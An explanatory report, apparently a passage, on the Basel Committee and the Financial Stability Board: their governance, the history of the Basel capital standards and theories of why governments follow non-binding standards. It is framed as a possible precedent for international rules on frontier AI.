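# The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board as precedents for international AI rules

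## What are the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board?

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are international committees of public officials who write common standards for the financial system. The Basel Committee, founded in 1974, deals with banks, and above all with how much of their funding must come from their owners. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies set up the FSB in 2009 to coordinate a wider range of financial authorities. Both are based in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use. Neither can order a government or a bank to do anything, but most large economies have written the two bodies' standards into national law.

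Governments might be able to use parts of the same method to make rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. Like banking, AI crosses borders and has no world authority over it. But two differences make this approach less certain to work: AI companies hold most of the expertise, and no AI disaster has yet pushed governments towards agreement as bank failures did.

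The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, has already written to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about frontier AI models, as the FSB (2026) announced in a press release of 31 August. His most immediate worry was cyberattacks, and he urged authorities to support "safe and responsible model release" as a priority.

### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. The Committee says its first task was to make sure that no international bank escaped supervision. Its first paper, the Concordat of 1975, therefore divided responsibility between the home supervisor (the authority in the country where a bank is based) and the host supervisor (the authority in another country where it operates).

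Membership has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which include Hong Kong and the European Union as well as countries. China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies joined only in 2009. The Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance* lists one member for some jurisdictions and several for others. India has only its central bank, while the United States has four bodies: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Every member is a central bank or a bank supervisor, so finance ministries and banks have no seat. Russia's central bank is still on the list, but the BIS has suspended its access to meetings.

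Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members send officials of about the rank of deputy governor or head of banking supervision, senior enough to commit their institutions. These officials generally meet three times a year and decide by consensus. Specialists from the member institutions do the technical work in standing groups and temporary task forces. Before adopting a standard, the Committee must publish a draft and invite comments, normally for 90 days.

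The Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision oversees the Committee. It appoints the chair, approves changes to the charter and endorses major decisions. Its members are the governors and chief supervisors of the same institutions that sit on the Committee, so the officials who negotiate a standard mostly answer to their own superiors. The BIS provides the Committee's secretariat, a support office whose professional staff are mostly on temporary loan from the Committee's members.

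### The Financial Stability Board

The FSB has a wider mandate than the Basel Committee and a more political membership. Its members include finance ministries and securities regulators as well as central banks and bank supervisors. According to the press release on frontier AI, the FSB covers 24 countries and jurisdictions. Other FSB documents give 25 because they also count the European Union. The Basel Committee covers the same jurisdictions plus Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden.

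Ten international bodies are also members of the FSB. Four are financial institutions in the broad sense: the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the BIS and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The other six, including the Basel Committee, set standards or bring together central bank experts. The Plenary, the FSB's decision-making body, has 59 representatives from the member jurisdictions and 14 from the international bodies, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. Larger economies and financial centres get more seats, but the Plenary decides by consensus, without voting.

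The FSB reports to the G20's finance ministers, central bank governors and heads of government. Much of its work is coordination. It monitors the financial system for weaknesses, reviews the work of the specialist bodies and checks whether members have done what they promised. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) also allows it to develop its own standards where a gap endangers financial stability and no other body is responsible for the subject.

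The FSB can operate with a small secretariat because its members employ the experts. In its annual financial report, the FSB (2026) reported 37.6 secretariat staff on 31 March 2026 and costs of 15.2 million Swiss francs for the year, of which the BIS paid 14.9 million. The accounts exclude the free office space and services that the BIS also provides, as well as a larger item, the time of the officials in national capitals who sit on the committees.

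### Standards without legal force

Neither body's charter gives it legal authority over its members. Under its charter, the Basel Committee "does not possess any formal supranational authority", and "[i]ts decisions do not have legal force". Article 23 of the FSB charter reads: "This Charter is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." Neither charter is a treaty that a parliament ratified. The FSB has had legal personality since 2013, but only as a non-profit association under Swiss law.

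Basel Committee members instead promise to apply its standards at home by an agreed date, to let other members review how they did so, and to promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". FSB members make similar commitments. Lawyers call such arrangements soft law, meaning written international commitments that are not legally binding but that the parties expect each other to follow.

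Soft law of this kind becomes binding only through national law. Once the Committee agrees on a text, each member takes it through its own country's rule-making process. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), a law journal article, describes the Committee encouraging members to use whatever authority they have at home to enact and enforce its guidelines. A bank in Frankfurt that falls short of the capital rule has broken a European Union regulation, so European and German supervisors can act against it, but officials in Basel cannot.

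The standards are also minimums, and members may set stricter ones, as the United States does for its largest banks. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six of these banks face a higher capital surcharge under US rules than under Basel's, though changes under way at the Federal Reserve could narrow the gap.

Salience, which is how much attention the general public pays to an issue, is low for the FSB's ordinary work. The FSB says it generally writes for "a specialist audience". In the year to March 2026 it held one public consultation, which drew nine public responses. That gives a fair idea of who normally takes part in the FSB's work, but a calm year is a poor guide to how people feel about banks after a crash.

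### Bank capital, and why other countries' rules matter

Most of the Basel Committee's best-known work concerns bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A bank might lend 100, using 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders' stake shrinks to 3 and the depositors are safe. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the shareholders lose everything and the bank owes its depositors 2 more than it has. The shareholders' 8 counts as capital because it absorbs losses first, even though the bank has lent it out along with the deposits.

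Bankers have a reason to want less capital. A yearly profit of 1 is a 12.5% return on capital of 8 but a 25% return on capital of 4, ignoring the interest on the extra deposits. The owners of a bank with less capital therefore do better in good years. If the bank makes large losses, they can lose no more than they put in, and depositors, other lenders or taxpayers bear the rest.

A government that lets its banks hold little capital shifts some of the risk to other countries. Its banks can lend at lower margins and take business from foreign competitors, who can then argue for looser rules at home. When such a bank fails, foreign banks that lent to it also lose money. In *Just get it done*, a speech by the Committee's then Secretary General, Esho (2025) put banks' foreign claims at more than $37 trillion in mid-2025, over 50% more than ten years earlier, and warned of a "race to the bottom"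 without common minimum standards. Esho was defending the Committee's own standards, but conceded that weaker ones can promote growth in the short run, which makes loosening them tempting.

The stated aims of the Basel Committee's first capital standard were to strengthen the international banking system and to remove "a source of competitive inequality" between banks under different national rules, which is as much about trade as about safety.

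### The capital ratio

Under the 1988 Basel Capital Accord, now usually called Basel I, a bank's capital had to reach 8% of its risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Risk-weighted assets are the total of a bank's assets after each is multiplied by a percentage that stands for its riskiness. Without these weights, the rule would have treated a loan to a struggling company like a loan to the government.

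Suppose a bank holds 100 each in government bonds, home mortgages and loans to companies. Basel I gave a risk weight of 0% to the bonds of most rich countries' governments, 50% to mortgages and 100% to company loans.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 300 | | 150 |

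Eight per cent of 150 is 12, so the bank needs 12 of capital against 300 of assets. It would need 24 if all its assets were company loans and none if they were all government bonds, although governments do sometimes default. The weights therefore greatly affect how much capital a bank needs, and much of the later history of the Basel standards concerns disagreement over who should set them.

Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004, kept the 8% minimum but changed how banks measured risk. Banks could use either more detailed standard weights or, with their supervisor's approval, their own statistical estimates, known as internal models. Basel II also added two further "pillars" to the minimum ratio: a supervisor's review of each bank's overall position, and public disclosure so that investors could judge banks for themselves.

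Basel III, which followed the financial crisis of 2007–09, raised both the quality and the amount of capital required of banks. The strictest class, common equity tier 1 (CET1), consists mostly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 consists of CET1 plus some instruments similar to shares, such as bonds with no repayment date that take losses while the bank is still running. The 8% total may also include certain long-term debts, which protect depositors only once the bank has failed.

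| | Basel I (1988) | Basel II (2004) | Basel III (2010–2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Higher-quality capital within that total | 4% tier 1 | 4% tier 1 | 6% tier 1, including 4.5% CET1 |
| Source of risk weights | A few fixed classes | Finer standard weights or internal models | Revised standard weights; a floor under modelled results |
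| Buffers of CET1 on top | None | None | 2.5% at all times; up to 2.5% more in credit booms |
| Leverage ratio | None | None | Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of total exposures |
| Liquidity rules | None | None | Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress; stable funding over one year |
| Surcharge for the largest banks | None | None | 1% to 3.5% of CET1 |

The buffers work differently from the minimum. The capital conservation buffer is the 2.5% that applies at all times. A bank that dips into it may stay open, but faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. If the example bank's risk weights stayed the same, the minimum and this buffer together would require capital of 15.75 (10.5% of 150), compared with 12 under Basel I.

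The leverage ratio ignores risk weights. It requires the bank to have capital of 3 per cent of 300, or 9, which changes nothing because the bank already needs more than that. For a bank with 300 of government bonds and no other assets, the leverage ratio raises the requirement from zero to 9. Esho calls this overlap "a design feature – not a bug", since each measure covers a weakness in the other. The liquidity rules address the separate danger that a bank may own more than it owes and still run out of cash if its depositors all leave in the same week.

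According to Esho, every member has adopted the first set of these rules, which covers the amount and quality of capital, the buffers, the leverage ratio and liquidity. The second set revises the calculation of risk-weighted assets. By late 2025, its parts on credit risk and operational risk (losses from fraud, system failures and the like) were in force in over 80% of member jurisdictions, while the part on market risk was behind schedule. Each jurisdiction has equal weight in that percentage, so Luxembourg counts as much as the United States.

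### The FSB's rule for the largest banks

The surcharge in the last row of the table applies to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would endanger the world financial system. The Basel Committee designed the scoring method, which covers a bank's size, complexity, cross-border business, links with other institutions and how easily others could replace its services. The FSB publishes the resulting list every November and sorts the banks into five buckets with rising surcharges.

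The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks. As the Chinese business news service 第一财经 reported in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), the top bucket is empty and JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth, where the surcharge is 2.5%. Five banks are in the third, seven in the second and sixteen in the first. The empty bucket is meant to show the biggest banks that they would face a higher surcharge if they grew further.

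The FSB's own main contribution deals with what happens when a G-SIB fails despite its capital, which involves finance ministries and the authorities that wind up failed banks as well as supervisors. Its November 2015 standard on total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) requires these banks to fund themselves partly with long-term debt that the authorities can cancel or convert into shares when the bank fails. Investors in that debt, rather than the government, then bear the losses and provide the new capital.

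Since 2022 the minimum has been 18% of risk-weighted assets or 6.75% of total exposures, whichever is higher, with a later timetable for banks from emerging economies such as China. If the example bank were a G-SIB, it would need 27, because 18% of its risk-weighted assets is 27 and 6.75% of its total exposures is only about 20. The capital of 12 that covers the basic 8% requirement would count towards the 27, and debt of this kind could supply the other 15. The bank would have to meet the buffers in addition. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025), banks on the list also need plans for an orderly winding-up and face closer supervision. National authorities impose all of these requirements, as they do the Basel ratios.

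## What events and interests produced their standards?

Most of the standards that made banks hold more capital followed a failure or disaster that made governments willing to accept rules they had resisted or ignored. A crisis was rarely enough by itself, because officials also had to agree whose banks would bear the cost. After the debt crisis of 1982, reaching that agreement took almost six years.

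The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board had no existing world body to build on. Verdier's *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (2013) traces the gap to 1944, when the Allies designed a monetary system that encouraged governments to restrict cross-border capital movements. The planners expected little private international banking and created no body to supervise it. By 1973 their system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed and banks were expanding abroad. The number of US banks with foreign branches grew from fewer than ten in 1960, with assets below $4 billion, to more than 100 by 1977, with assets of $230 billion.

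### Herstatt and the Concordat

German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a small private bank in Cologne, on 26 June 1974 after it lost heavily on currency speculation. Banks that had paid Deutsche marks to Herstatt that day had not yet received the dollars it owed them in New York. Franklin National Bank, a much larger American bank, collapsed the same year. Lending between banks suffered, and supervisors saw that a failure in one country could hurt banks in others.

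*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein 2024) recounts that the G10 central bank governors decided in September 1974 to set up the committee that became the Basel Committee. They did not plan for it to set a world capital standard. George Blunden, its first chairman, wanted officials to learn from each other and ruled out "far-fetched attempts to harmonise" the members' systems of supervision.

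The Concordat followed within about a year. It made the home supervisor mainly responsible for monitoring the solvency of a bank and its foreign branches. But the governors' officials did not settle the expensive questions of which country would lend to an international bank in trouble, repay its depositors, or take charge of winding it up.

Later failures exposed gaps in the Concordat, and the Committee filled some of them quickly. It revised the text in 1983, a year after the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano failed. In 1992 it issued minimum standards for supervising international banks, a year after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had escaped effective supervision for years. Verdier argues that the Committee could act quickly because sharing information and dividing up work gives regulators more reach without reducing their discretion, and large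 banks have little to gain by opposing it. Capital rules cost banks money and were much harder to agree on.

### The debt crisis and the road to the 1988 Accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American countries followed. The nine largest US banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140% of their combined capital, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. If the three countries had repaid nothing, the losses would have exceeded the banks' combined capital.

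The US government responded by having the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lend the debtor countries money so they could keep paying the banks. The IMF needed $8.4 billion from the United States for this, which Congress had to approve. In return, Congress demanded stricter supervision and more capital at American banks. It wrote these demands into the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which required US regulators to set minimum capital levels and to press other countries to strengthen their banks too.

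The demand for other countries to act came partly from American banks. They said that higher capital requirements at home would handicap them against foreign competitors, above all Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital and by the mid-1980s held more than a third of international lending.

In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested to the central bank governors in Basel that banks hold capital of at least 5% of total assets, without risk weights. The governors rejected the idea, but the Committee's experts kept working on ways to compare capital across countries. They could draw on work by officials of the European Economic Community, who had already sorted assets into three classes weighted at 0%, 20% and 100%. Several people sat on both the European and the Basel committees, so by 1986 much of the method existed, but the experts still had no minimum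 that their governments would accept.

In January 1986 US regulators proposed their own risk-weighted rule. American banks again protested that it would apply only to them, and the Federal Reserve looked for a foreign partner. It found one in the Bank of England. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005) sets out the Bank's motives. The Bank wanted a way to deal with guarantees and similar commitments that did not appear on banks' balance sheets. It also hoped to head off a European standard it disliked, and London's banks were complaining about Japanese competition.

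William Taylor of the Federal Reserve and Brian Quinn of the Bank of England began negotiating over bank capital in the autumn of 1986. Each country counted some instruments as capital that the other did not, so the negotiators divided capital into two classes. The first held the instruments both countries accepted, and banks could count these without limit. The disputed instruments went into the second, which could not exceed the first. The two countries announced their agreement in January 1987. They had bypassed the Basel Committee, which now faced a deal between the world's two leading financial centres.

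### What Japan won

Japanese bankers believed the capital standard was meant to slow their growth, but they feared that refusing it would shut them out of New York and London, so they concentrated on changing its terms. Japanese banks owned large shareholdings in other companies, many of them worth far more than the banks had paid, and wanted to count these unrealised gains as capital.

When the Committee met in April 1987, the American and British officials objected that share prices were too volatile, and the Germans opposed any widening of the definition of capital. Japan's Ministry of Finance was isolated. In June, Taylor took a delegation to Japan, where the ministry showed him that the US-British formula ranked Japanese banks well below American ones. Yet the credit rating agency Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its top grade and had downgraded many of the big American banks. This comparison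 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the ratings partly reflected a belief that the Japanese government would not let a bank fail. The Americans still gave way on the principle, because seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese and an agreement without Japan would have been of little use to them.

In London on 13 September 1987, officials from the three countries settled how much of their unrealised gains on shares banks could count as capital. Japanese banks had first asked for 70%. They got 45%, roughly what a bank would have kept if it had sold the shares and paid tax of 50% to 60% on the profit. The gains went into the second class of capital.

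Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee, later said that its members had set the 8% minimum capital ratio "by the seat of the pants". Amrein reports that suggestions within the Committee were 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987, and that most banks already had ratios between 7% and 10%. The Committee published its draft in December 1987, and the governors approved the Accord in July 1988.

Japan's concession turned out badly for its banks. A bank that had paid 10 for shares now worth 110 had an unrealised gain of 100 and could count 45 of it as capital. If the shares fell by half, to 55, the gain fell to 45 and the bank could count only about 20. Japanese share prices did fall by about half after 1989, as the deadline for meeting the 8% requirement approached.

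### Did the Accord shift costs onto Japan?

Political scientists disagree about whether the Accord solved a common problem or moved a cost from one country's banks to another's. Kapstein (1989) argues in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* that it solved a common problem. New financial instruments had made national rules less effective, but a country that tightened its rules alone would drive business elsewhere. In Kapstein's account, officials escaped this dilemma because they had come to share an understanding of the risks and because the United States and Britain led.

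Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the Basel Accord offered no joint gains. In their account, American politicians had promised tougher rules at home and wanted to protect their own banks from the competitive damage. They therefore sought an international rule that would move income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other countries agreed only after the United States had used the importance of its market to make the status quo impossible.

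The sequence of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how the deal came about. In 1984, the other governors turned Volcker down when he could offer them only the benefits of a safer system, but they moved quickly once the US-British agreement threatened access to New York and London. Kapstein also says powerful states played a part, so the disagreement is mainly over whether Japan lost.

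Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, used share prices to estimate the effect of the Accord and found a gain of 31.63% for shareholders of Japanese banks. The effect on other countries' banks was not statistically significant. Investors apparently did not think that the Accord would shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, which counts against the view that it did, though this does not settle what American politicians intended. Share prices also depend on what investors had expected, so some of the gain may have been relief that the terms were not harsher.

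Tamura, who interviewed Japanese officials, adds that the Ministry of Finance itself wanted a rule because it had been trying since the early 1980s to make banks hold more capital, and the banks had resisted. During the talks it warned bankers to expect severe terms, and the banks raised about 10 trillion yen between 1987 and 1989 by issuing shares and similar securities. In 1992 the ministry got a capital requirement written into Japanese law, which it had failed to do before. Former officials have an interest in describing a negotiation as a success, but the law and the share issues are matters of record. Quillin also concludes that investors saw the outcome as a Japanese victory, but that conclusion rests largely on Tamura's and Wagster's work, so it is hardly separate evidence.

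Another explanation, which Beth Simmons gave in 2001 and Tamura examines, emphasises market pressure. Once the leading financial centres adopt a standard, banks elsewhere have reason to copy it to protect their reputations. One officer at Dai-Ichi Kangyo, then the world's largest bank, did plan to advertise a high capital ratio to customers. But Moody's had been giving top ratings to Japanese banks with very little capital, so banks were not under market pressure to hold more before governments required it.

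In David Singer's account, as summarised by Verdier, regulators have to satisfy legislators who want safer banks that can still compete. They turn to an international standard when a shock makes it impossible to achieve both at home. The Latin American crisis hit American and British banks at the same time, so regulators in both countries needed such a standard. Singer's explanation, unlike Oatley and Nabors's, does not depend on anyone having wanted to hurt Japan.

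The record fits a mixture of these accounts. Pressure from Congress and American banks explains why the United States wanted an international rule, and the threat to market access explains why Japan negotiated. But Japanese officials won terms their banks accepted and a reform the officials themselves had wanted, so Oatley and Nabors go too far in saying there were no joint gains.

### The Asian crisis and the Financial Stability Forum

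The next crisis led to a new body but no new capital rule. In 1997 and 1998 investors pulled money out of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and Malaysia, and several of these countries' banking systems nearly collapsed. The G7, a group of seven rich countries, blamed weak financial regulation in the region. In 1999 it created the Financial Stability Forum to bring finance ministries, central banks and regulators together with the international bodies that wrote standards.

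Helleiner (2010) describes the Financial Stability Forum as a small operation in Basel under Andrew Crockett, who also ran the Bank for International Settlements. Within months the Forum admitted Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore, but none of the countries at the centre of the crisis. It chose 12 existing standards to promote around the world and left the IMF and the World Bank to check whether countries applied them.

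The countries that negotiated the 1988 rule also had to apply it to their own banks, but this time the richer countries were mostly asking others to change. Three of the Asian governments needed IMF loans and promised extensive reforms to get them. Verdier, drawing on research by Andrew Walter, reports that much of what followed was cosmetic compliance, in which governments meet the letter of a standard while national rules or lenient supervision defeat its purpose. For example, supposedly independent bank supervisors still answered to politicians.

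### Basel II, a rule without a crisis at home

Basel II looks like an exception to the pattern. When the Committee published its first proposal in June 1999, neither the United States nor the large western European economies were in a banking crisis. Japan was, but the main complaint behind the new rule was that the 1988 risk weights were outdated.

The old weights treated a loan to a top-rated company the same as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. Banks could therefore reduce their capital requirements without reducing their risk. They packaged their safest loans into securities, sold these to investors and kept the riskier loans. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this way came to more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest US banks.

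The Committee considered two remedies. Supervisors could take risk weights from outside agencies such as Moody's, or they could let banks use their own estimates. The Committee had set a precedent for the second in 1996, when it allowed banks to use internal models to estimate possible losses on traded securities and currencies. Members argued about both. German officials delayed the first draft to protect advantages that the old rule gave their banks, and European governments said that internal ratings would favour American banks, which already used them. Small and large banks also disagreed. The final text appeared in June 2004, five years after the first proposal.

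Critics say that the largest banks got their way. Lall (2009) says these banks gradually gained disproportionate influence over the Committee's work. In a later chapter, Lall says that they "effectively rewrote the standards" so that they could set their own requirements, which left the most dangerous institutions with the least capital. In *Transnational Feedbacks, Soft Law, and Preferences in Global Financial Regulation*, Newman and Posner present the outcome as the victory of one American coalition over another. The winning coalition consisted of the Federal Reserve, the Treasury, the securities regulator and the international banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which has to repay depositors when a bank fails, led the losing coalition.

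The large banks had reason to want the second Accord, though saying they rewrote the rules is probably too strong, given how much European and American negotiators disagreed about internal ratings. The banks had no such reason in 1988. *The Wealth Effects of the Risk-Based Capital Requirement in Banking* (1990) found that shares in a sample of large banks generally fell when the Committee announced its plans for the first Accord, and that shares in banks short of capital fell furthest.

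Basel II is only a partial exception. Officials wrote a detailed international standard without a crisis at home, but they did so by offering the biggest banks something they wanted. Verdier finds that accounting standards and common disclosure forms for companies selling shares abroad also made progress without a crisis, because they saved large firms money.

### The 2008 crisis, the FSB and Basel III

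The crisis of 2007–09 hit the United States and Europe together, and this time heads of government took charge. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed in September 2008. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 met in London, turned the Forum into the FSB and widened its membership to include all the G20 countries. Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, became its chairman. Like the Forum, the FSB could "at best cajole or jawbone" governments, according to Institutional Investor's *Higher Authorities*.

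The Basel Committee already had a framework it could tighten, Basel II. According to the Committee's own history, members saw the need to strengthen it even before Lehman failed. They issued principles on liquidity the month Lehman collapsed and raised the requirements for complex securities and trading in July 2009. The governors and heads of supervision agreed on the outline of Basel III in July 2010 and announced the new minimum ratios in September. The G20 leaders endorsed the package in November, a month before the Committee formally agreed on it.

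This was far quicker than in the 1980s, but the trade-off was a slow introduction, with most of the requirements taking effect in stages between 2013 and 2019.

The Committee took longer to deal with banks' internal models. Its own studies had found that banks' calculations of risk-weighted assets varied worryingly, and many investors had stopped trusting the published capital ratios. In 2017 the Committee kept the models but limited what banks could gain from them. Under the output floor, modelled risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method. If the standard method gives a bank 200 and its model gives 100, the bank must use 145.

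### From trigger to enforcement

The table counts the years from each trigger to an agreed text and then to the deadline for applying the rule in full. It dates the financial crisis from 2008. The Committee and the FSB set the deadlines, and many countries missed them.

| Trigger | Rule or body | Agreed | Due in full | Years from trigger to agreement | Years from trigger to full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
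| Herstatt, 1974 | Concordat | 1975 | No deadline | 1 | – |
| Latin American debt crisis, 1982 | Basel I | 1988 | End of 1992 | 6 | 10 |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Financial Stability Forum | 1999 | – | 2 | – |
| No crisis at home; first proposal in 1999 | Basel II | 2004 | End of 2007 | 5 (from proposal) | 8 (from proposal) |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | FSB | 2009 | – | 1 | – |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Basel III, first part | 2010 | 2019 | 2 | 11 |
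| Financial crisis, 2008 | Loss-absorbing debt for the largest banks | 2015 | 2022 | 7 | 14 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Basel III, second part | 2017 | 2028 | 9 | 20 |

Governments could set up a committee or divide responsibilities within a year or two of a shock, but every capital rule in the table was due to apply in full at least ten years after the crisis behind it. Part of the delay is deliberate, since banks that have to raise capital quickly may cut lending instead. But the delay also means that a rule may take effect after the officials who agreed to it have left and the public has lost interest. Verdier argues that as a crisis recedes, politicians worry less about safety and more about whether their banks can compete.

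Several crises led to little international action. Britain had a serious banking crisis in 1973 and 1974, when lightly supervised lenders got into difficulty. It responded with a national law, the Banking Act of 1979, which required only that a bank's capital be "appropriate". Japan's banks were in trouble for most of the 1990s, but this did not lead to a stricter international standard.

Singer argues that an international rule needs a shock in several leading countries at once. The best evidence comes from outside banking. In the early 1990s, securities regulators tried to agree on capital standards for firms that trade shares and bonds. Only Britain was facing a crisis in that industry, the United States and Japan were indifferent or hostile, and the talks failed. Insurance regulators did not attempt a common capital rule until the 2000s. These are only a few cases, but they include failures,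 which most accounts of the 1988 Accord leave out.

A shared shock did not guarantee a rule on every subject. In 2013, Verdier found that countries still had no effective way to wind up an international bank together, and that each tended to seize whatever assets it could for its own creditors. The Committee had left that problem out of its 1975 Concordat, and the FSB did not issue its standard on loss-absorbing debt until 2015.

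## Why do governments follow standards that have no legal force?

A government that ignores a Basel standard breaks no law. Yet *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour* (Quillin, 2004) compared the rules of 18 developed countries and found that most had put the 1988 Accord into effect in some form by 1991, ahead of the deadline. Many countries outside the Committee also adopted it.

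Legal scholars Chris Brummer and Pierre-Hugues Verdier explain compliance differently. Brummer argues that outside pressure makes the standards partly enforceable. Verdier argues that governments mostly comply when their regulators, their large banks or the most powerful states want the rule anyway.

### Brummer's theory and Verdier's reply

*Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance* (Brummer, 2010) argues that financial soft law can be "harder" than it looks because of how it is enforced. Brummer's *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* describes three sources of pressure. Regulators meet the same foreign colleagues year after year and want to keep a good reputation with them. Investors may avoid banks and countries that fall short. Institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries and can attach conditions to loans. Brummer also admits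 that this system has structural weaknesses that the treaty-based World Trade Organization largely avoids.

Verdier first asks who gains from a rule. National regulators, the financial industry and the governments of the great powers can each defeat an international standard, either by blocking it or by making sure nobody applies it properly. A standard therefore needs strong support from at least one of them and no serious resistance from the others. Verdier allows one exception. After a crisis, governments sometimes impose capital rules that banks oppose, but these rules weaken as memories of the crisis fade.

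In 2002, securities regulators agreed to help with each other's investigations, and this agreement easily met Verdier's conditions. Like the Concordat, it placed little burden on regulators and large firms, and the United States wanted it because its regulator was probably the heaviest user of such help. In the 2010 fiscal year, that regulator made 605 requests to foreign authorities and answered 457 of theirs. Capital rules seldom meet these conditions because banks bear the cost.

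Verdier also gives a reason why governments never replaced these weak arrangements with a treaty. In the 1970s, bank supervisors had no mandate to bind their countries and often did not know each other. They set up informal committees because they needed no one's permission to do so. Regulators, large banks and powerful governments all gained influence through these committees, so they have little reason to give them up.

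Brummer and Verdier disagree most about what happens when a powerful government or industry stops wanting a rule. If Brummer is right, reputation and market pressure should keep the rule in place for a while, whereas on Verdier's account compliance should gradually weaken, probably without any announcement.

### Regulators who write the rules at home

The officials who negotiate in Basel often also write the bank rules in their own countries. Most legislatures have handed the details of financial regulation to a central bank or a specialised agency, because the subject is technical and the rules need frequent revision. Many of these officials can therefore put an agreed text into force without a vote in parliament.

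The United States applied Basel I through ordinary regulation. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 had already given American banking agencies the authority to adopt the 8% minimum capital ratio, so they didn't need a new law. To stop them, opponents would have had to persuade Congress to pass one, which is much harder than persuading it to do nothing.

Verdier observes that regulators resist standards that would require new legislation and prefer less ambitious ones that fit their existing powers. The record of compliance therefore somewhat overstates how well non-binding standards work, because many of the hardest subjects never became standards.

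Politicians can still overrule a regulator, cut its budget or close it. After the 2007–09 crisis, American politicians closed the Office of Thrift Supervision and British politicians closed the Financial Services Authority. During the Basel II talks, the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, announced that Germany would not support the new Accord unless it treated loans to small and medium-sized companies more favourably. In the European Union, the main capital rules also need the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments, so supervisors cannot promise that the text they negotiated will pass unchanged.

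### Host supervisors who control access to their markets

A bank that wants to operate abroad needs the host country's permission, and the host supervisor can make this depend on how the bank's home country regulates it. Lyngen (2012), in *Basel III*, describes how the United States and Britain used this power after agreeing on a standard in January 1987. They hinted that foreign banks might have to meet it to buy a bank in either country, or perhaps to do business there at all. Germany had resisted the standard as costly for its banks, but it gave way, as did Japan.

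The European Union later put similar pressure on the United States. A 2002 directive required every financial conglomerate active in Europe to have consolidated supervision, in which one authority oversees the whole group. Several major American groups had no such supervisor. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) satisfied the European requirement by creating a programme for the largest investment banks.

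The SEC's programme used capital rules based on Basel II, without the overall leverage limit that applied to American commercial banks. The investment banks took on more debt than the commercial banks and made higher profits until the crisis, when, as Verdier notes, all of them failed, merged or needed a government rescue. The EU's control over market access was enough to get these firms supervised, but could not ensure that the supervision was strict.

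The strength of this mechanism depends on how attractive the host's market is. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London, but a small country that made the same demand might lose its foreign banks. Host countries can also protect themselves without changing anyone else's rules. The United States, for example, does not allow branches of foreign banks to take retail deposits. A foreign bank that wants to take them must set up a separate American subsidiary with its own capital.

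### Investors and rating agencies

Beth Simmons and other political scientists argue that Basel I spread so widely partly because investors could charge weakly regulated banks more to borrow and rating agencies could downgrade them. Verdier finds this illogical, because governments would not need the rule if investors already insisted on enough capital. Since investors do not, there is little reason to expect them to enforce the rule.

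The behaviour of rating agencies supports Verdier. Moody's has written that it sees "no automatic correlation" between a bank's regulatory capital and its rating, and in the 1980s it gave top grades to thinly capitalised Japanese banks. Investors worry when a bank falls below its legal minimum, but mainly because they expect the supervisor to act.

Outsiders also cannot see much of what they would need to know to judge a bank or its supervisor. Before it failed, Lehman Brothers used transactions known as Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller in its published accounts. Investors know even less about whether a foreign supervisor makes banks admit their bad loans.

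Market pressure works better for standards that save companies money, such as accounting standards, than for higher capital requirements, which offer a bank's shareholders no comparable benefit.

### Published grades and peer reviews

For most of its history the Basel Committee did not systematically check whether members kept their promises. Supervisors disliked judging one another. Even the Committee's general principles of good supervision, which outsiders could use to assess national authorities, came about only under pressure from the IMF.

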